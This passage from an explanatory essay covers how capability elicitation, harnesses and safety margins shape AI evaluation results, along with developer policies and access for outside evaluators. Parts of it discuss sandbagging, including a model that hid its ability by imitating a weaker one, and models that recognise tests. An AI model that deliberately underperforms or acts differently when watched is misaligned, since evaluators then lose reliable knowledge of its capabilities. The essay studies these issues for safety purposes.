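The forecasts also implied that the elicitation gap would persist. They were 33 points apart, but the actual scores were only about 2 points apart. Since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores in simple scaffolds had risen by 44 points and the best public scores by only 17, so progress would have looked much faster when measured with a simple scaffold. These figures are rough because the simple scaffolds weren't identical. The gap probably narrowed because newer models can do for themselves much of what elaborate scaffolds used to do. This bias is in the opposite direction to the one in AISI's cyber tests,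 so under-elicitation can make progress look either too slow or too fast.

### One scaffold for all models, or the best for each?

A standard scaffold removes the general bias from a comparison and prevents developers from raising their model's rank through better scaffold engineering. But it doesn't remove the interaction between model and scaffold, and a scaffold designed around one model's behavior may put another at a disadvantage. Choosing the best scaffold for each model reduces that problem and comes closer to what a determined actor could achieve. The comparison is then fair only if testers work equally hard on every model. A model that gets more attempts will also gain more from chance, because testers keep its highest score.

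METR takes a middle course by trying to give each model suitable software rather than identical software. For each new model, it uses a small development set to choose among scaffolds such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, fixes any spurious failures, and then evaluates the model on a separate, larger test set.

### The case of ARC-AGI-3

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much can depend on this choice. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed.

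ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind the benchmark, originally tested every model with the same system prompt and no custom harness. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's own intelligence, not that of the engineers who build a system for a particular task. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on a familiar game environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

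In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness was limiting the performance of the company's models. The harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and a few brief notes. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

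OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context management, which for Astra preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the scores on the foundation's unpublished games.

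| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the harness made a large difference at every setting. Extra spending can't explain the difference, because the Provider Adapter runs always cost less ($17,332 at maximum effort, compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness). The harness also changed the apparent value of reasoning, since raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness and less than 1 point in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's policy is to use single runs, so small differences between rows may be noise.

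ARC Prize treats the Standard scores as the like-for-like comparison because every model gets the same minimal interface, which is designed to favour no provider and supplies all the information needed to solve the games. The model has to decide what to write down, and the foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to do this.

The case for the Provider Adapter is that it matches how people use the model. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. The settings are also available to outside developers and weren't made for this benchmark. Noqta, a technology website, reports that ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet allowed general settings open to all customers but not harnesses built to solve the benchmark.

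Neither harness isolates the models' abilities. The Standard harness uses the same software for every model, but it removes hidden reasoning, which probably lowers scores more for models trained to depend on it. The Provider Adapter avoids this problem but uses different software for each company's models, so a comparison between companies also reflects the quality of their context management. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the method that gives its models higher scores.

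The benefit of retained reasoning and compaction seems to differ even between OpenAI's models. At maximum effort, they closed 29% of the gap between Sol's score and 100%, but 96% of the gap for Astra. The comparison is rough because Sol played the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder, and OpenAI ran Sol's test itself.

ARC Prize has since changed its policy and now labels the results from each harness and reports them separately. The ARC Prize testing policy describes the two sets of results as answers to different evaluation questions.

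Readers still have to keep the two sets of results separate. OpenAI's launch page for Astra gave only the 99.9% score and presented it as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of that score with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The Next Web had itself published that comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's improvement over Sol is 55 points instead of 92.

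A richer harness can also push models so close to 100% that the test no longer separates them. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source agent toolkit, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, though the two scores may not come from the same games. Opus 5 trails Astra by about 33 points in the Standard harness, but if the claim is right, that gap disappears when each has a richer one. This would show only that both models can finish these games with help, since harder games might still reveal a difference.

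### Revisions that don't come from elicitation

A published trend can also shift when testers change the tasks or the analysis. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. In January 2026, it switched to a larger set of tasks, and the estimate rose by 11% to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from becoming too extreme, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

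Neither revision means that METR found a better way to elicit the models' abilities. Both are small compared with the error bars on a single horizon, which span about a factor of two in each direction. But an error that mainly affects recent models distorts a trend in the same way as a changing elicitation gap. If horizons double six times in two years and a correction then lowers the last value by 20%, the trend loses about a third of a doubling, and the doubling time rises from 4.0 to 4.2 months.

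The gap between one model's December estimate and another's April estimate would include the effects of both revisions as well as the real difference between the models. METR lists its original and current task suites as separate series, so readers can avoid this problem by taking both estimates from the current suite.

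## What do evaluators and regulators do without a fixed calibration?

A company has to decide whether to release a new model although nobody knows how much more other people will get out of it than its testers did. Companies leave a margin below the dangerous level, test again at intervals, and sometimes treat a model as dangerous before the tests are conclusive. Researchers and governments also want more detailed reporting of test conditions and more access for outside evaluators.

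### Safety margins

A safety margin is the distance between the capability that would be dangerous and the lower level at which testers raise the alarm. For a time horizon, the margin can be a factor *m*. Let *g* be the ratio between the horizon a determined actor could get on the day of the test and the horizon the testers measured, and suppose this ratio grows by a factor *r* each year. The margin will last *t* years, until the next test, if

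*m* > *g* × *r*^*t*

If actors can get twice the measured horizon and that ratio triples each year, a fourfold margin is still enough after six months (2 × √3 ≈ 3.5) but not after a year (2 × 3 = 6). Testers know neither the current ratio nor how fast it grows, so any margin they choose is partly a guess.

Anthropic used to have a numerical margin. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) between current models and a dangerous threshold, according to the changelog in the 2026 version. If a developer tests after every fourfold increase, growth between tests can use up most of that buffer and leave only a factor of 1.5 for errors. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, so missing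 one of them could exhaust what was left.

The buffer was also hard to apply. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its public log of the policy that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer (Anthropic, 2026). Some evaluations had also left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

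Anthropic then dropped the number, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This wording avoids false precision, but outsiders can't check whether a model is far enough away, and a company in a hurry could persuade itself that a small distance is enough.

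### How a margin can run out

Suppose testers decide that an 80% time horizon of 8 hours on hacking tasks would be dangerous. They leave a fourfold margin by setting the alarm at 2 hours. They assume that attackers can afford 2.5 million tokens per task and test a model with that budget. The measured horizon is 1.8 hours, so the company releases the model.

Then tokens get cheaper. AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increases the horizon at the frontier from about 2 to 14 hours. If the growth between those two points follows a power law, the horizon is proportional to the budget raised to the power 0.65. With ten times the tokens, the released model's horizon would be

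1.8 × 10^0.65 ≈ 8 hours

Attackers with the same money reach the dangerous level after one year if the price of tokens falls tenfold in that year, or after a little over three years if the price halves every year. A new scaffold that lengthens the horizon by half would bring the date forward, because attackers would then need about five times the original budget instead of ten. The model's weights haven't changed, and the original measurement may have been accurate for the budget it used.

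The example favors the testers, because real attackers can already afford 50 million tokens per attempt. But the 14-hour estimate is an uncertain extrapolation.

### When to test again

Testing more often reduces the margin needed, because the gap has less time to grow. Anthropic has changed its rules on this several times:

| Version of the policy | Margin | When to assess again | Elicitation effort |
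|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sixfold buffer in effective compute | Included a three-month interval | 1% of compute |
| October 2024 | Informal estimates of how scaling and research would change results | Fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements | Match the expected efforts of potential adversaries |
| July 2026 | No fixed number; a written analysis of the risk | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models | "Significant effort", with no set amount |

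Anthropic lengthened the interval in 2024 because testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. One round had finished three days late because the teams were still improving their elicitation. In the formula above, a shorter interval lowers *t*, but rushed testing can raise *g*, so testing more often doesn't always make a margin safer.

The 2026 policy no longer uses compute as a trigger. Each Risk Report must cover all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks related to misalignment or automated research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of either kind.

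A new elicitation method is not one of these triggers. If somebody publishes a much better scaffold the week after a Risk Report, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to retest its released models. The next report must describe the evidence about their capabilities, but the policy doesn't say the evaluations must be new. The 2024 version came closer to requiring this, since improvements made after training counted towards its six-month limit.

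AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's 2025 framework as treating any one-time elicitation in a frontier model as a lower bound on its capabilities. OpenAI planned to combine frequent "Scalable Evaluations" with more rigorous but less frequent "Deep Dives". This could reveal how much the Scalable Evaluations miss. If a model scores 45% on a Scalable Evaluation and 60% after a Deep Dive, testers could lower the alarm threshold for the Scalable Evaluation by 15 points. But the difference may change with the next model, so they would have to keep repeating the Deep Dives.

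OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lists research categories, which cover abilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet qualify for routine tracking. OpenAI says it is investing in better elicitation for these, and AI Lab Watch notes that sandbagging is one of them. The framework may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI intended to revise its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

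### Acting before the tests are conclusive

A developer can also apply stronger safeguards as soon as it can't rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios reported that many Astra and cyber-related research workloads were on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard.

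In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI reported that further evaluations had led it to conclude that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The early caution was therefore justified, but one case can't show how often such a rule would restrict a harmless model.

Anthropic took a similar approach to a threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had promised a report on sabotage risks for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 anyway.

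With this approach, developers don't need to know exactly how capable a model is, but they still need a reason for doubt, which usually comes from test results. Astra's preliminary scores were high enough to worry OpenAI. A badly under-elicited model might score so low that nobody considers applying the precaution.

Some safeguards depend even less on scores. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes protections for each stage of a model's life. The first are isolated test environments during research and close monitoring when staff use the model internally. A developer can apply these to every new model before it has any capability results.

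### When elicitation can set an upper bound

A successful run shows that a model can do at least that much, but someone approving a release needs assurance that it can't do more than a certain amount. Redwood Research examines when elicitation can provide that assurance.

In its account, testers first choose a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into a company's code each month. They then build a similar test task, elicit the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate to the real risk. Elicitation can bound two different things.

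Human-bounding elicitation estimates an upper bound on what people could do with the model. The testers hire a red team to stand in for the attackers. If the red team has 100 full-time contractors, it probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, so its best result is a reasonable upper bound on theirs. The argument depends on comparing labour and skill, so the red team doesn't have to find the limit of what the model can do.

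Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates an upper limit on what the model itself might do in deployment. A model might do badly in tests and much better in deployment because something there triggers abilities that the tests didn't. Testing by a strong red team doesn't rule this out, since the model may be holding back from the red team too.

Prompting a helpful-only model, one trained not to refuse, can provide the second kind of bound if its training has removed every likely cause of underperformance. Training can plausibly remove reluctance to cause harm. A reluctant model will probably show its reluctance on many training tasks, so including a few dangerous tasks should be enough. Sandbagging is harder to remove because a model might do it only on the few tests that matter most.

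Fine-tuning can remove sandbagging only if the model also sandbags during training. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks that testers split at random, five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set and so not being used in training. If it sandbags on two, the chance that both are in the test set is still 22%.

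The training also has to penalise underperformance. If a model can do better than the people who write its demonstrations, imitating them may lower its score. Models may also work differently from people. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to imitate the humans could remove a useful strategy.

Redwood Research thought the models of the time could barely plan targeted sandbagging. It also argued that a model that underperforms on only a few tasks looks suspicious next to its other results, and that ordinary training will probably correct a model that underperforms on many. The auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues weakens the argument about suspicion, because Cedar imitated a weaker model and so hid its ability without looking suspicious.

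Companies have begun to make arguments of this kind in public. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report's list of limitations includes the possibility that these capabilities are stronger, and that models recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

### Why open weights are the hard case

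An upper bound from a red team holds only for the conditions under which the team worked, so it no longer applies once better scaffolds or training methods appear. If the model is still on the developer's servers, the developer can give its red team the new methods, test again, and tighten the safeguards if the result is worse. Redwood Research describes this as treating a changing deployment as a series of short periods in which nothing changes.

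Retesting is much less useful once the weights are published. Anyone can fine-tune the model and keep improving it for years, and although retesting could still warn the public, the developer can't undo the release. A red team would have to stand in for the whole machine learning research community, including people who haven't yet started work on the problem. The developer therefore needs to forecast how much other people will improve the model and leave a margin large enough to cover errors in that forecast.

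For a secured model, a fourfold margin may be reasonable if the developer retests every few months. For an open-weight model, *t* in the earlier formula has no upper limit, so no fixed margin is enough if the gap keeps growing at a steady rate. Growth will probably slow eventually, and newer models may make the old one irrelevant to attackers. But a developer relying on either possibility needs evidence that a test before release can't provide.

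### Does this make every negative result provisional?

One objection is that if better elicitation can always turn up, testers could spend any amount of money and still be unable to say that a model is safe. The logic is right, and the costs can be large. At about $10 per run, ten attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks cost about $7,000. But AISI cites a software test on which a recent model used up to a billion tokens. At the highest price AISI paid for a run, just under $60 for up to 50 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200, so 710 runs of that size would cost about $850,000. Staff time may cost even more, since METR's elicitation procedure could occupy a small team for a month.

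Testers can limit the cost by deciding in advance whose abilities they want to bound. A red team that stands in for lone attackers doesn't need a billion tokens per task if lone attackers couldn't pay for them. Testers can also stop when more elicitation couldn't change the decision. If the alarm is set at 60%, a model that scores 10% after a serious effort needs less further work than one that scores 50%. A model that has already passed 60% needs none for that decision, because the company has to apply the safeguards anyway.

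A provisional result can also be good enough. A company that can restrict a model in six months only needs a bound that will probably hold until then. This reasoning applies only to reversible decisions, so it doesn't help with releasing a model's weights openly. It also doesn't cover damage that happens before the next test.

### Reporting the budget

AISI addresses the problem of budgets by testing frontier models at several of them, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reporting how the results change. It reports both how consistently a model solves tasks (reliability) and the hardest tasks it can solve (reach).

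It is also working on "minimum informative budgets". The idea is to raise a model's token budget until the longest task it can solve stops getting longer. Suppose a model can solve tasks that take a human up to 2 hours when it has 2.5 million tokens, up to 6 hours with 10 million, and still only 6 hours with 50 million. A test with 10 million tokens would then have been informative, but 2.5 million would have been too few. If the model instead reached 14 hours with 50 million tokens, the testers wouldn't yet have found an informative budget.

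This helps testers tell whether a model is weak or the test budget was too small, but only for the scaffold they used. A model can stop improving in one scaffold because it keeps repeating the same answer, and then improve again in another. Testing with large budgets will also remain expensive unless AISI can forecast the results from low-budget runs, as it plans to.

OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports specify what claim the test was designed to support. Evaluators may want to know whether a model can plausibly do something, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how models compare under equivalent conditions. One score can't always serve all these purposes, which is why ARC Prize now publishes results from its two harnesses separately. OpenAI also wants reports to explain how the evaluators checked for problems that could invalidate a result.

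### What academic papers leave out

Academic papers often don't report even basic settings. *Frontier Lag* searched 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Among those on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on. Only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the evaluation. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

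GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, depending on the reasoning setting. A reader who sees only "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" in an abstract can't tell whether the researchers tested a small model with reasoning turned off.

Several small shortfalls can also add up to a large one. If nine choices each let a model show 95% of what it could do, and their effects multiply, it shows 63% overall. At 90% each, it shows 39%. *Frontier Lag* gives an example that ends at 12%, but this isn't an estimate of the typical shortfall. Better settings in one area can compensate for worse ones in another, and four of the factors in the example also involve a change of model.

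The audit's best-known result is that the median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best available on Epoch AI's capability index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But for the 746 papers that stated their evaluation date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. For many other papers, the audit estimated the date, and an estimate that is too late makes a model look more outdated than it was. Researchers who report their dates may also choose newer models, so the typical gap is unclear.

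The audit also measures what papers report, which may differ from what the researchers did. A paper that doesn't mention its reasoning setting may have used the best one. A newer model might also have failed the same test. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist for authors and suggests that journals enforce it and funders make grants conditional on it. Better disclosure would let readers see which models and settings a result covers, though it wouldn't remove any elicitation bias.

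### What governments ask for

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. All three affect how well an outsider can elicit a model's abilities. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. A company could interpret it as a few weeks with the public version of a model, while an evaluator might expect a version without refusals and permission to fine-tune it.

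In the United States, CAISI, which is part of NIST, depends on voluntary agreements to test models. The Next Web reports that CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations since 2024, at first under agreements with only two companies. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since signed agreements. Published advice from NIST and CAISI includes better statistical models for error bars and ways to detect cheating. Both can make a score more accurate without showing how much of a model's ability the test missed.

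Government institutes in different countries also test models together. South Korea and Singapore, for example, recently finished joint tests of whether AI agents leak data. The international network of institutes recommends choosing the level of elicitation to suit the question, and keeping the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for the final score. Joint tests can expose differences between teams, but not a bias that the teams share. In the joint exercise on agents, one model ran out of tokens on most of the hacking tasks it failed. If several institutes had used the same cap, their results might have agreed closely and still been too low.

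### How much access do outside evaluators get?

Outside evaluators can try methods that the developer didn't think of, and they have less reason than the developer to want a low score. But good elicitation needs time and access. METR had too little access in its early study of GPT-4 and too little time in its test of o1. Charnock and colleagues describe limited access, limited information and short deadlines as common problems. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* concludes that METR, CAISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

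Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators need white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) went further and called for evaluators with the same access as employees. Outsiders had often tested only the final version shortly before release, which is too late for risks that arise while the company is using the model internally. Apollo Research had a stake in this proposal because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

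Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Later that month, six companies signed a White House document that includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that evaluators still have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. Evaluators can reduce such conflicts by refusing the companies' money. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute was asked on X whether Google DeepMind had paid the institute for an audit, and replied that it had taken no compensation for the work.

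Access alone doesn't make a test informative, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) says. If an evaluator with complete access tries one prompt for two days and doesn't find a capability, that is still only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested. More access lets evaluators try more settings, but they also need the time to use it and the freedom to publish what they find.

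Anthropic's 2026 policy lets outside reviewers publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information, and it bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. It guarantees a full outside review only when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Reviewers receive the report and have 30 days to comment, but the policy doesn't require them to test the model. They could notice that a basic technique was missing, as one was in Anthropic's 2024 evaluations, but they would probably not discover a better one. In October, Aswad (2026) questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation would create meaningful oversight.

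OpenAI took its first concrete step on November 16, when it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase.
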